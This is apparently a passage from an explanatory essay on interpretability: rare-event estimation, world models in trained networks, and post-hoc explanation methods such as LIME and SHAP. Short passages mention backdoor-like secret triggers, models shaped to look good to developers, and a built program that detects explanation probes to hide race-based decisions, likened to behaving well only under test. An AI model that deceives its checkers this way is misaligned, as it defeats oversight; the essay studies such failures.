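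Higher orders make the estimate more accurate but take more computation. A layer of 256 units has almost 17 million third-order combinations. Wu and colleagues found a compact way to store the highest-order cumulants, which makes the calculation about n times faster, where n is the number of units in a layer. They also had to separately handle combinations that include the same unit more than once. The dropped terms are small for combinations of different units, which are only weakly related in a wide random network, but not for combinations that repeat a unit, because a unit is perfectly related to itself. Without this correction, the error did not shrink as the networks got wider.

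### The theorem and the tests

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a typical error of ε. Each run takes about n² multiplications per layer, so the total is on the order of n²/ε² multiplications. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs only on the order of n/ε², a factor of n fewer.

The theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers, random weights and polynomial activations in place of ReLU. It also requires a fairly small error ε. As the width n grows, ε² must shrink at least as fast as 1/n², but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. At a width of 256, that is roughly the accuracy sampling reaches with 65,000 runs. For larger errors, the paper proves only that its basic method matches sampling. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so it guarantees an advantage in sufficiently wide networks but not at any particular width.

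They therefore tested the method on ReLU networks 256 units wide, using some 17 billion samples to establish the true averages. With four hidden layers (the layers between input and output), it beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. With eight, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise it for real hardware.

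The results on rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the four-layer networks so that a unit gave 1 if its total exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, then used cumulant propagation to estimate how often it gave 1. A tester could run 5,695 samples with the same amount of arithmetic. If the true probability is 1 in 570,000, the tester has a 99% chance of seeing no cases and estimating zero, and a 1% chance of seeing a case and overestimating the probability at least a hundredfold. At that probability, cumulant propagation had a typical error of less than 30%. It remained more accurate than sampling and three other methods until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695. By the rule of three, 5,695 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,900.

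The rule of three holds for any mechanism, provided the trials are independent and representative. The accuracy of cumulant propagation, however, is an average over networks with random weights, so it does not guarantee accuracy on a network that someone has trained or chosen.

### Trained networks and real inputs

Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that tracks only the low-order ones will then miss them. A network that responds to one secret phrase, like the lock with its 30-press code, could have unremarkable low-order cumulants. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspect that the method would need advice about which cumulants to track, and that another program could build up this advice during training. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) explains that watching the training may be essential, because structure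 could be as hard to find in the finished weights as in scrambled code.

Another obstacle is that the method starts from a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for what people type into a chatbot. ARC proposes to learn about the inputs by sampling, for example how often people ask for help with homework, and to calculate only the model's response. It reasons that training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, but nothing has shaped users' questions to mislead anyone.

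ARC has tried earlier methods on small trained language models. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, methods that used the models' internals predicted rare outputs better than plain sampling. But the best method, importance sampling, still involved running the model. Importance sampling runs it more often on inputs likely to produce the rare output, then corrects for having favoured them.

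### Can calculation always match sampling?

ARC conjectures a "matching sampling principle", which holds that for any kind of network, or any other computation, there is a "mechanistic" way to estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling does, using about the same amount of computation. The estimator may use an explanation of the particular network. This explanation can be about as long as the list of the network's weights and need not make sense to a human.

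ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Suppose a program takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, about a million combinations, and a rough analysis suggests that its output is almost always 0. Someone then tries 100 combinations at random and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average output at 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only those 100 cases as 1 and estimate about 0.0001, until someone supplied a reason for the pattern. The rule of three, like the sampler, assumes that unchecked cases resemble checked ones.

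The estimator would be badly wrong if the program always gave 1 and no explanation was available, so the conjecture holds only if every such pattern has a reason. The Alignment Research Center argues for this with the example of a circuit that has 100 yes-or-no inputs and should give 1 half the time, but does so 49% of the time. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the cause lies in how the circuit's parts are connected, an explanation can identify it. If instead only ten of the inputs matter, and the circuit happens to give 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations, an estimator that is given those ten inputs can check every combination in fewer runs than sampling takes.

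Most progress since May 2026 has been on problems that don't involve training. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that compete with sampling on several random mathematical problems, such as estimating what share of possible answers satisfies a random set of logical conditions. In June, ARC opened a public contest to improve its algorithms, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026). The contest began with random networks of eight hidden layers, the depth at which the most detailed version had performed worse than sampling.

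ARC also made the stronger conjecture that calculation can always do strictly better than sampling. Sampling's squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so its total over all N grows without limit, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. The conjecture was that a mechanistic estimator could always keep its own total finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports that this holds for several problems but not in general. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample and the disproof. The original principle, which requires only that calculation match sampling, is still open.

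Trained networks remain the main gap. In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights were trained. But *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC's researchers don't yet fully understand any non-trivial case in which a network has structure that an explanation must describe. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gave it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, he called the language model GPT-5.6 "a giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic". Finding out how often it solves a certain kind of maths problem still requires running it on such problems and counting the correct answers.

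## Does a learned system that answers correctly contain a correct model?

A system can answer familiar questions correctly without containing a correct model, because simpler methods often give the same answers. But if it succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks, theorists can prove that it contains a model in a limited sense. A world model is a learned system's internal representation of whatever it makes predictions about. Researchers have looked for world models in networks trained on board games, taxi routes and planetary orbits, where they already knew what a correct model would be.

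### Must a good controller be a model?

Fourteen years after Ashby described the sealed box, he and the engineer Roger Conant argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) that controlling a system well requires building a model of it.

Conant and Ashby's theorem covers a regulator that responds to changing situations, as a thermostat responds to the weather. The situation and the response together determine an outcome, such as the indoor temperature. They called a regulator optimal if the outcome varies as little as possible, and proved that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same situation in the same way.

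To prove this, suppose that when it is 0° outside, the furnace in the earlier example sometimes burns 4 litres of oil and sometimes 3, so the house is sometimes at 20° and sometimes at 15°. If the furnace always produced whichever of those temperatures is more common overall when it is 0° outside, the outcomes would vary less, so this regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator might still alternate between two responses with the same outcome, but it would work just as well with only one of them, which leaves one response for each situation.

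Conant and Ashby counted any such rule as a model of the system. The furnace's rule is a model only in the sense that the amount of oil burned depends on the weather. It does not give the temperature the house would reach if the furnace burned 2 litres instead. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *General agents contain world models* that the rule can even give the same response in every situation. If a lamp's brightness depends only on its switch, the best way to keep it steady is to leave the switch alone whatever the weather, and under the theorem that would count as a model of the weather. Conant and Ashby also measured success only by how little the outcome varied, so a house that stayed at 5° all year would count as perfectly regulated.

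Conant and Ashby concluded that the brain must build models of its surroundings to keep the organism alive. Their theorem can't establish this, because it counts even an untouched switch as a model, though the conclusion may still be true.

### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a stronger result by considering agents that can achieve many different goals. In their definition, a world model gives the probability of each possible result of each action in every state of the environment.

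Suppose a robot can pull a lever that sometimes opens a door, and a researcher wants to know how often. The researcher gives the robot a goal it can achieve either by opening the door at least 70 times in the next 100 pulls or by opening it fewer than 70 times. The robot has to commit to one of these options with its first action. If it is good at achieving goals, it will choose the more likely one, so its choice shows whether the lever works more or less than about 70% of the time. The researcher can estimate the probability by repeating this with other numbers, without looking inside the robot or seeing the door.

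The theorem limits the error in such an estimate:

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Here P is the true probability, n is the longest chain of subgoals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. If an agent handles chains of 101 subgoals and succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, a researcher can recover a probability of 0.5 to within 0.075. For a probability of 0.01, the possible error is 0.015, which is larger than the probability. Even a very capable agent may therefore contain no useful information about rare events.

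The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and to less general agents. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues tested agents that failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer chains.

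But Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent pursues only goals it can reach with its next action, even perfect success reveals nothing about the probabilities. This matters because people often judge learned systems on single steps, such as the next word or the next legal move. When the theorem does apply, it shows only that the agent's behaviour determines a model. The agent may not use that model to plan, and the theorem does not locate it in the weights.

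### Right for another reason

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of single-step success. In its version of Connect Four, two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal unless its column is full. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

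A learned system can answer correctly by using a shortcut, a rule that works on the training and test data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied neural networks that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the others, and a network could tell almost perfectly where an X-ray came from. Suppose half of the X-rays came from the first system and half from the others, and a program judged each one only by its source. Given one sick patient and one healthy patient, it would pick out the sick one 79% of the time (counting ties as coin tosses). Within a single hospital, it would do no better than chance. The real networks often performed worse at hospitals that had not supplied their training data.

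Two years later, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google showed that a good test score may not show which rule a network has learned, a problem they called underspecification. They trained image classifiers repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. The classifiers scored almost equally well on ordinary test images but differed much more on distorted ones. Networks that examined photographs of the eye also differed more when the photographs came from an unfamiliar type of camera.

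These studies showed that some networks had learned the wrong rule, or that equally good networks had learned different ones. To find out what a network had learned instead, later researchers used simpler tasks in which they could compare the network with the correct model.

### Reading and editing a game board

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Working out the colours on the board from a list of past moves therefore requires replaying the game and tracking every flip.

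In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of squares, without the rules or a picture of the board, and had to predict the next move. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. To check that it wasn't relying on memorized games, the researchers trained another version without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves. That removed a quarter of all possible games, and the error rate was 0.02%.

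They then trained probes to read the board from the network's activations. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. It had to be fairly complex, because a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network represents discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, so the code for black and white swaps at every turn. Linear probes trained on "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white got 99.6% of squares right.

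A probe can score well even if the network does not track flips. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated that a classifier that knew who had placed each disc but ignored all flips would get about 80% of squares right. The linear probe for black and white did worse than that, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The probe for "mine" and "yours" did much better, which is evidence that the network tracks them.

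The network might still represent the board without using it, so Nanda and colleagues tested this by editing its activations. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they pushed the activations in the direction that the probe read as "mine", then checked whether the network predicted the legal moves for the altered board. Measured against those moves, its predictions over 1,000 cases averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues had already shown, using a more complicated editing method, that this works even for boards that no legal game could produce. The network can't have seen those boards in training, so it is unlikely to be recalling what players did in similar positions.

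It also matters where researchers make an edit. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a transformer that can predict moves in different versions of Othello. Researchers rotated its activations to switch it from the classic game to a version called Iago. When they did this in any of the first seven layers, the model predicted Iago moves nearly as well as usual throughout the game, but when they did it in the eighth and last layer, its predictions started well and got worse as the game went on. By the last layer, the network had already computed the board position using its representation for the classic game, so the edit could only convert the result into the representation for Iago.

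Othello-GPT sometimes seems to identify legal moves before it has worked out the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, in the second half of a game, they could often read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggested that the network also uses simpler rules when few empty squares remain. Editing its internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it may combine several methods.

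In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks trained on Othello would rely on the board when learning something new. They gave each possible board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks on 100 labeled move lists. A network that relied on the board should then give the same label to any two move lists that lead to the same position. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70, and one with no Othello training scored 0.71. The Othello network did worse than the one without Othello training at giving different labels to different boards.

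A different type of network, trained to write out the board, often made mistakes that left the set of legal next moves unchanged. It had recovered enough of the board for the original task. But two boards with the same legal moves now may have different legal moves two turns later, just as two of Moore's machines can respond identically to several button presses and then differ.

### A street map with impossible streets

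In a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues used the same idea to test three transformers that gave directions in Manhattan. They represented the streets as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links, and generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. The first transformer trained on the shortest routes, the second on routes that would be shortest if street lengths were changed slightly to mimic traffic, and the third on random routes.

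All three networks passed the usual tests of whether they had learned the map. Nearly every turn they suggested was legal, and linear probes could identify the current intersection from their activations at least 91% of the time. The first network also found the shortest route 97% of the time when the two places had never appeared together in its training data.

But if two routes lead to the same intersection and the driver has the same destination, the same turns should be possible from there. The networks often allowed different turns. On a measure of this consistency, where the true map would score 1, the first two networks scored 0.10 and 0.05, and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50. The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the third network's directions. It included streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. Random errors could not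 explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct directions at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

They then forced the networks to take detours by replacing some of their turns with other random legal turns. The table shows how often the networks still produced a valid route to the destination.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on shortest routes with altered street lengths | Trained on random routes |
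|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The first network's training routes averaged about 40 steps, so a 1% chance of a detour at each step would interrupt roughly a third of routes of that length. Since 31% failed, it seems that a single detour was usually enough to stop the network from completing the route, whereas a driver with a map would have found another way.

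Without detours, the three networks looked almost equally good. This resembles D'Amour's result, except that here the training data also differed. A shortest route never doubles back, so the first network had no examples of recovering from a wrong turn, while random routes contain many. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. When they forced Othello-GPT to make unexpected moves, the version trained on random games continued almost perfectly, but a version trained on tournament games failed immediately. Good players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain little information about what happens after an unexpected move.

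### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applied to other problems. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that could predict orbits had learned anything like Newton's law.

They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new ones were almost perfect, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a network that already works with forces. According to Newton, the force is

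F = G m₁ m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, the researchers gave the network 1% of the correct forces and asked for the rest, and its answers were poor. They also trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems, then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fitted its answers. For five different samples of solar systems, they got five different laws, all nonsensical. In one of them the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of one mass and did not depend on distance at all. When they instead fitted a simple model to the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

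Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to how Vafa and colleagues had presented the data to the network. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network started training with no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Even after training, a linear probe could only roughly recover positions from the network's representations of the bins, and a network without accurate positions can't calculate distances or forces.

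Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on ordinary coordinates, adding random noise to make them more robust. When these networks could see 100 past positions, they still did not rely mainly on forces. Linear probes could read the size and shape of the ellipse from their activations almost perfectly (R² = 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit), but the force less well (0.9). When a network could see only the last two positions, the probes recovered the force better (R² = 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

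Two positions are enough for Newton's method, for the same reason that an observer could predict Ashby's pendulum from its last two angles. Over a short time step t, the next position is roughly

2 × (present position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × t².

The first two terms continue the planet's current motion, and the last one bends its path towards the sun. A network given only two positions has to compute that bend from the planet's distance from the sun. Given 100 positions, it can instead fit a curve to the path and extend it.

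The networks that fitted ellipses made better predictions because noise in any one position affected them less. So a more accurate network is not necessarily closer to the underlying mechanism. An ellipse is also a correct model of a single planet going round a fixed sun. If a second large planet pulled on the first, the ellipse would no longer be correct, but the force from the sun would stay the same and the new planet's force could be added to it. Liu and colleagues therefore suspect that the network with forces would predict better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. Their linear probes also cannot show whether the networks use these quantities.

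Networks that produce identical outputs can differ inside. In 2025 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that draw a picture by calculating the brightness of each point. People had bred some of these networks on a website by repeatedly choosing the pictures they found interesting, and one of them drew a skull. The researchers used ordinary training to make another network draw the same skull. In the bred network, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth without changing the rest of the face. In the trained one, changing a weight tended to distort the picture in ways unrelated to the parts of a face. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large networks are similarly tangled inside, but their experiment covered only a few tiny ones.

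### Which tests can tell a model from a shortcut?

A new task can distinguish a model from a shortcut if the shortcut would fail on it. Garg gives an example from research on whether language models represent truth. Probes can use a model's activations to classify statements such as "one number is larger than another" as true or false. But a classifier that uses only the letters and words of such statements gets 97–99% of them right, so the probes' success there is weak evidence that the model represents truth. Garg then took probes and classifiers trained on statements about numbers and tested them on translations between Spanish and English. The classifier was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing, while the probes were right 97% of the time, so the probes had found more than a pattern in the wording.

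Such a result still depends on which new task someone tries. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe an earlier probe for truth that failed on negated sentences. They argue that probes alone cannot establish what a language model believes, and that researchers also need to observe its behavior in many contexts.

A system that fails a new task may still have a model. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may have learned how its environment works but plan badly. The Othello labelling test also involves further training, which can change the network, so the test measures how the network learns as well as what it already contains.

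Editing activations gives more direct evidence about the task a network already performs. If changing Othello-GPT's representation of a disc changes its predicted moves to match, its predictions depend on that representation. But the edit doesn't show that the network would use its board representation for any other task. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) makes a similar point about claims that language models understand the world. Calling Othello-GPT's board representation a world model adds no evidence that the network would use it for anything besides predicting moves.

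Testing a system outside its training range shows whether it can be relied on there, whatever it contains. The detours tested the taxi networks this way, and the storms left out of training tested the weather model. Such tests don't require access to the weights, but someone has to think of the right change to make. Someone who only needs the shortest route through open streets could safely use the first taxi network, but anyone expecting roadworks would do better with the one trained on random routes, even though its map is also wrong.

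## Can explanations built from outside show why a model decided?

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several ways of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the researchers decided they were too risky to use. A less accurate method had produced rules that people could read, and according to one of them, patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than others. The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same rule.

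*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the episode and reports the same pattern in a newer model. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. But a hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent those patients home, where they would have been in much greater danger than other pneumonia patients.

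### Why accuracy tests missed the problem

Caruana and colleagues had records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. They trained their model on 9,847 and tested it on the other 4,352. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of patients with asthma die if they get intensive care and 25% die without it. A model that puts their risk at 5% is right about both the training and test patients, because both groups had the same kind of care. It becomes wrong only when a hospital acts on it by withholding intensive care. The thermostat in the furnace example hid the effect of oil in a similar way.

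Whether the model is wrong therefore depends on its use. Caruana (2022) pointed out in a talk that it is a good model for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

The newer model made the problem visible because it adds up a separate contribution from each feature of the patient:

score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

The model then converts the score into a probability of death, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so a score of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise that risk to 23% or more. Each f is a graph that a doctor can look at, and ten more terms cover pairs of features, such as age and cancer. Having asthma lowers the score, and anyone who knows some medicine can see that this is suspicious and set the term to zero.

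Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason, and the original researchers had noticed neither effect. They could have corrected the neural networks for asthma, but they worried that they didn't know what else needed correcting. If pregnant women had also received especially intensive treatment, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective.

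Even with a readable model, an expert has to use other knowledge to estimate how many patients with asthma would die without intensive care, because the records cannot show this. People can see how this program calculates a risk, but it is still a black-box model of the patients because it describes which of them died without explaining how pneumonia kills.

### Imitating a model near one case

A hospital that already uses an opaque model can apply a separate method to produce what researchers call a post-hoc explanation of the model's decisions. Many such methods need only black-box access. They work by trying different inputs, recording the outputs and fitting a simpler model to the results, so the explanation is itself a black-box model of the original program.

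Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one of the best-known methods, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). To explain how a program classified a document, LIME works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the document and delete a random selection of words from each.
2. Run the program on every copy and record its output, f.
3. Give each copy a weight, π, that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
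4. Choose a few words and fit a formula, g, that adds a fixed amount for each of them present, so that the sum of π(f − g)² over all the copies is as small as possible.

The amounts in the formula are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted newsgroup messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The program classified 94% of the messages held back for testing correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" in the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. As in the asthma example, the test data had the same accidental pattern as the training data, so the rule worked there too.

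LIME can describe a model only in terms of features that someone has chosen. For images, these are usually patches of the picture, which LIME hides to make the altered copies. If a model classifies photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tint, no list of patches can explain that. A weighted sum may also imitate the model poorly, even close to the original input. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that users can check this by measuring how well the sum matches the model's outputs for the altered copies.

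### Sharing out the credit

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed a different method, SHAP. It is based on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. In SHAP, the members are the model's input features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output.

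The method reveals the features one at a time and records how much each changes the expected output. Because the change may depend on the order, it averages over every possible order. With M features, the score for feature i is

φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over all M! orders, S is the set of features revealed before i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain an output by adding up one score per feature, only this one has all three of these properties: the scores add up exactly to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model gives that feature more influence.

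Calculating the scores exactly is slow, so the software usually estimates them. The 46 features in the pneumonia data, for example, form about 70 trillion possible sets. A more basic difficulty is that the formula doesn't specify what a model's output should be when some of its inputs are unknown.

### Credit for a feature the model never reads

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates this with a model that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs x₁. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and each is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is ½ above the average output, so there is ½ to divide between the inputs.

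The observational version of Shapley values uses the expected output given the values of some of the inputs. If x₂ is known to be 1, x₁ must be 1 too, so the expected output is 1. The interventional version sets x₂ to 1 and lets x₁ vary as usual, so the average output stays at ½.

| | Observational | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output with neither input fixed | ½ | ½ |
| With only x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
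| With only x₂ = 1 | 1 | ½ |
| With both | 1 | 1 |
| Score for x₁ | ¼ | ½ |
| Score for x₂ | ¼ | 0 |

In the observational column, whichever input comes first gets the whole ½. Each input comes first in one of the two orders, so x₂ gets half the credit although the model never uses it. In the interventional column, x₂ makes no difference in either order.

Interventional scores measure how changing an input would change the model's output, while observational scores measure what learning a feature's value tells us about the output. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using observational averages but, to make the calculation easier, assumed that features were independent, which gives the interventional scores. Janzing and colleagues argued that this approximation was itself the right method and that attempts to improve on it were a mistake.

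Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice of score depends on the purpose. They trained a model on real loans to predict which borrowers would default, and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of score. They then set the top-ranked features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, so a rejected applicant who wants to know what would change the model's output needs the interventional score.

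In their other example, the aim was to learn about a disease, and the model was only a tool for finding genes that affect how a cancer responds to a drug. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and generated an artificial drug response from 40 of those genes. The model they fitted tends to use only a few genes from each correlated group, so it can leave out the gene that matters. Observational scores spread the credit over the group, and ranking genes by these scores found more of the 40.

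Both versions have drawbacks. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), the observational version requires a further model of how the features are related, while the interventional version runs the model on unrealistic inputs. In the example above, the interventional version has to try x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1, which never occurs. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how someone could exploit such unrealistic inputs. They built a program that judged defendants by race alone. Like a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, the program switched to a harmless feature whenever an input looked like one of the artificial ones that LIME or SHAP generates. The explanations then often pointed to the harmless feature.

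### The same scores for different models

Even when a model isn't designed to mislead, correct Shapley values may not answer the question someone has. Suppose one spam filter blocks a message only if it contains both "free" and "prize", and another blocks it if it contains either. We compare a message containing both words with a message containing neither. The word added second gets all the credit in the filter that requires both, while the word added first gets it all in the filter that requires only one. Averaged over the two orders, each word scores ½ in both filters. Yet deleting "prize" would get the message past only the filter that requires both words.

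In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result. It covers methods, including SHAP, whose scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and whose scores for the sum of two models equal the sums of the scores for each model. For model classes as rich as neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. This applies to predicting what a small change in the input would do, finding misleading cues that a model relies on, and advising people how to get a different decision.

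The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but they sometimes work. Interventional scores worked well in the loan experiment, where the model was a weighted sum and each score gave the exact effect of returning a feature to its average. But people could have read that model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding precisely what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For the spam filters, one run on the message without "prize" is enough.

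Another response is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that single-feature scores can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while group scores can succeed. An explanation that listed "free and prize together" would at least distinguish the two filters.

### Pictures that hardly depend on the model

Explanations of image classifiers are often saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that are supposed to have mattered most. Some methods for making these maps use the network's weights as well as its outputs. The maps can look convincing because they outline the object in the picture, but a program that only detects edges also outlines the object.

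Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested explanations of a network's decisions by replacing its weights with random numbers. The weights contain what the network has learned, so the explanations should change. The researchers randomised all the layers at once, or one layer at a time, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled ones. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that cannot show what a network has learned, because they were "independent of model parameters", in the words of a later review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024).

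*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the result depends on the pictures. If a photograph contains only one object, a good map of a trained network and a meaningless map of a random one may both outline it. The paper therefore used pictures containing both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted the right object for each trained network and its maps for a random network looked clearly different.

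Adebayo's test can therefore make a usable method look bad. Passing it is also weak evidence for a method, since a map may depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Researchers usually can't check for this because they don't know the correct map. They still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier designed to show how much each patch contributes to its decision. The classifier's maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights.

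### Rudin's case for readable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because then it could replace the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and a person whose loan or parole depends on the decision can't tell whether their case is one of those.

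Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models are less accurate. One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can use more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. Rudin and her colleagues had found three rules that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS on records from a county in Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences.

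The hospital data support her. The table shows how often each model predicted a higher risk for a patient who had the bad outcome than for one who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest, which combines many decision trees | 0.846 | 0.767 |
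| LogitBoost, which adds simple rules one after another | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Caruana's readable model | 0.858 | 0.783 |

In the 1990s the neural networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, which would put them level with the readable model. Rudin had a general reason to expect results like this, because when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be readable. D'Amour's image classifiers showed the danger of having many equally good models, but someone free to choose among them can choose one that people can check.

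This helps less when a model is large. Caruana's model for return visits had more than 4,000 terms, too many for a doctor to examine, so the researchers showed the six that added most to each patient's risk. A doctor can use those six to question one prediction, but could miss a mistake like the asthma rule among the other terms.

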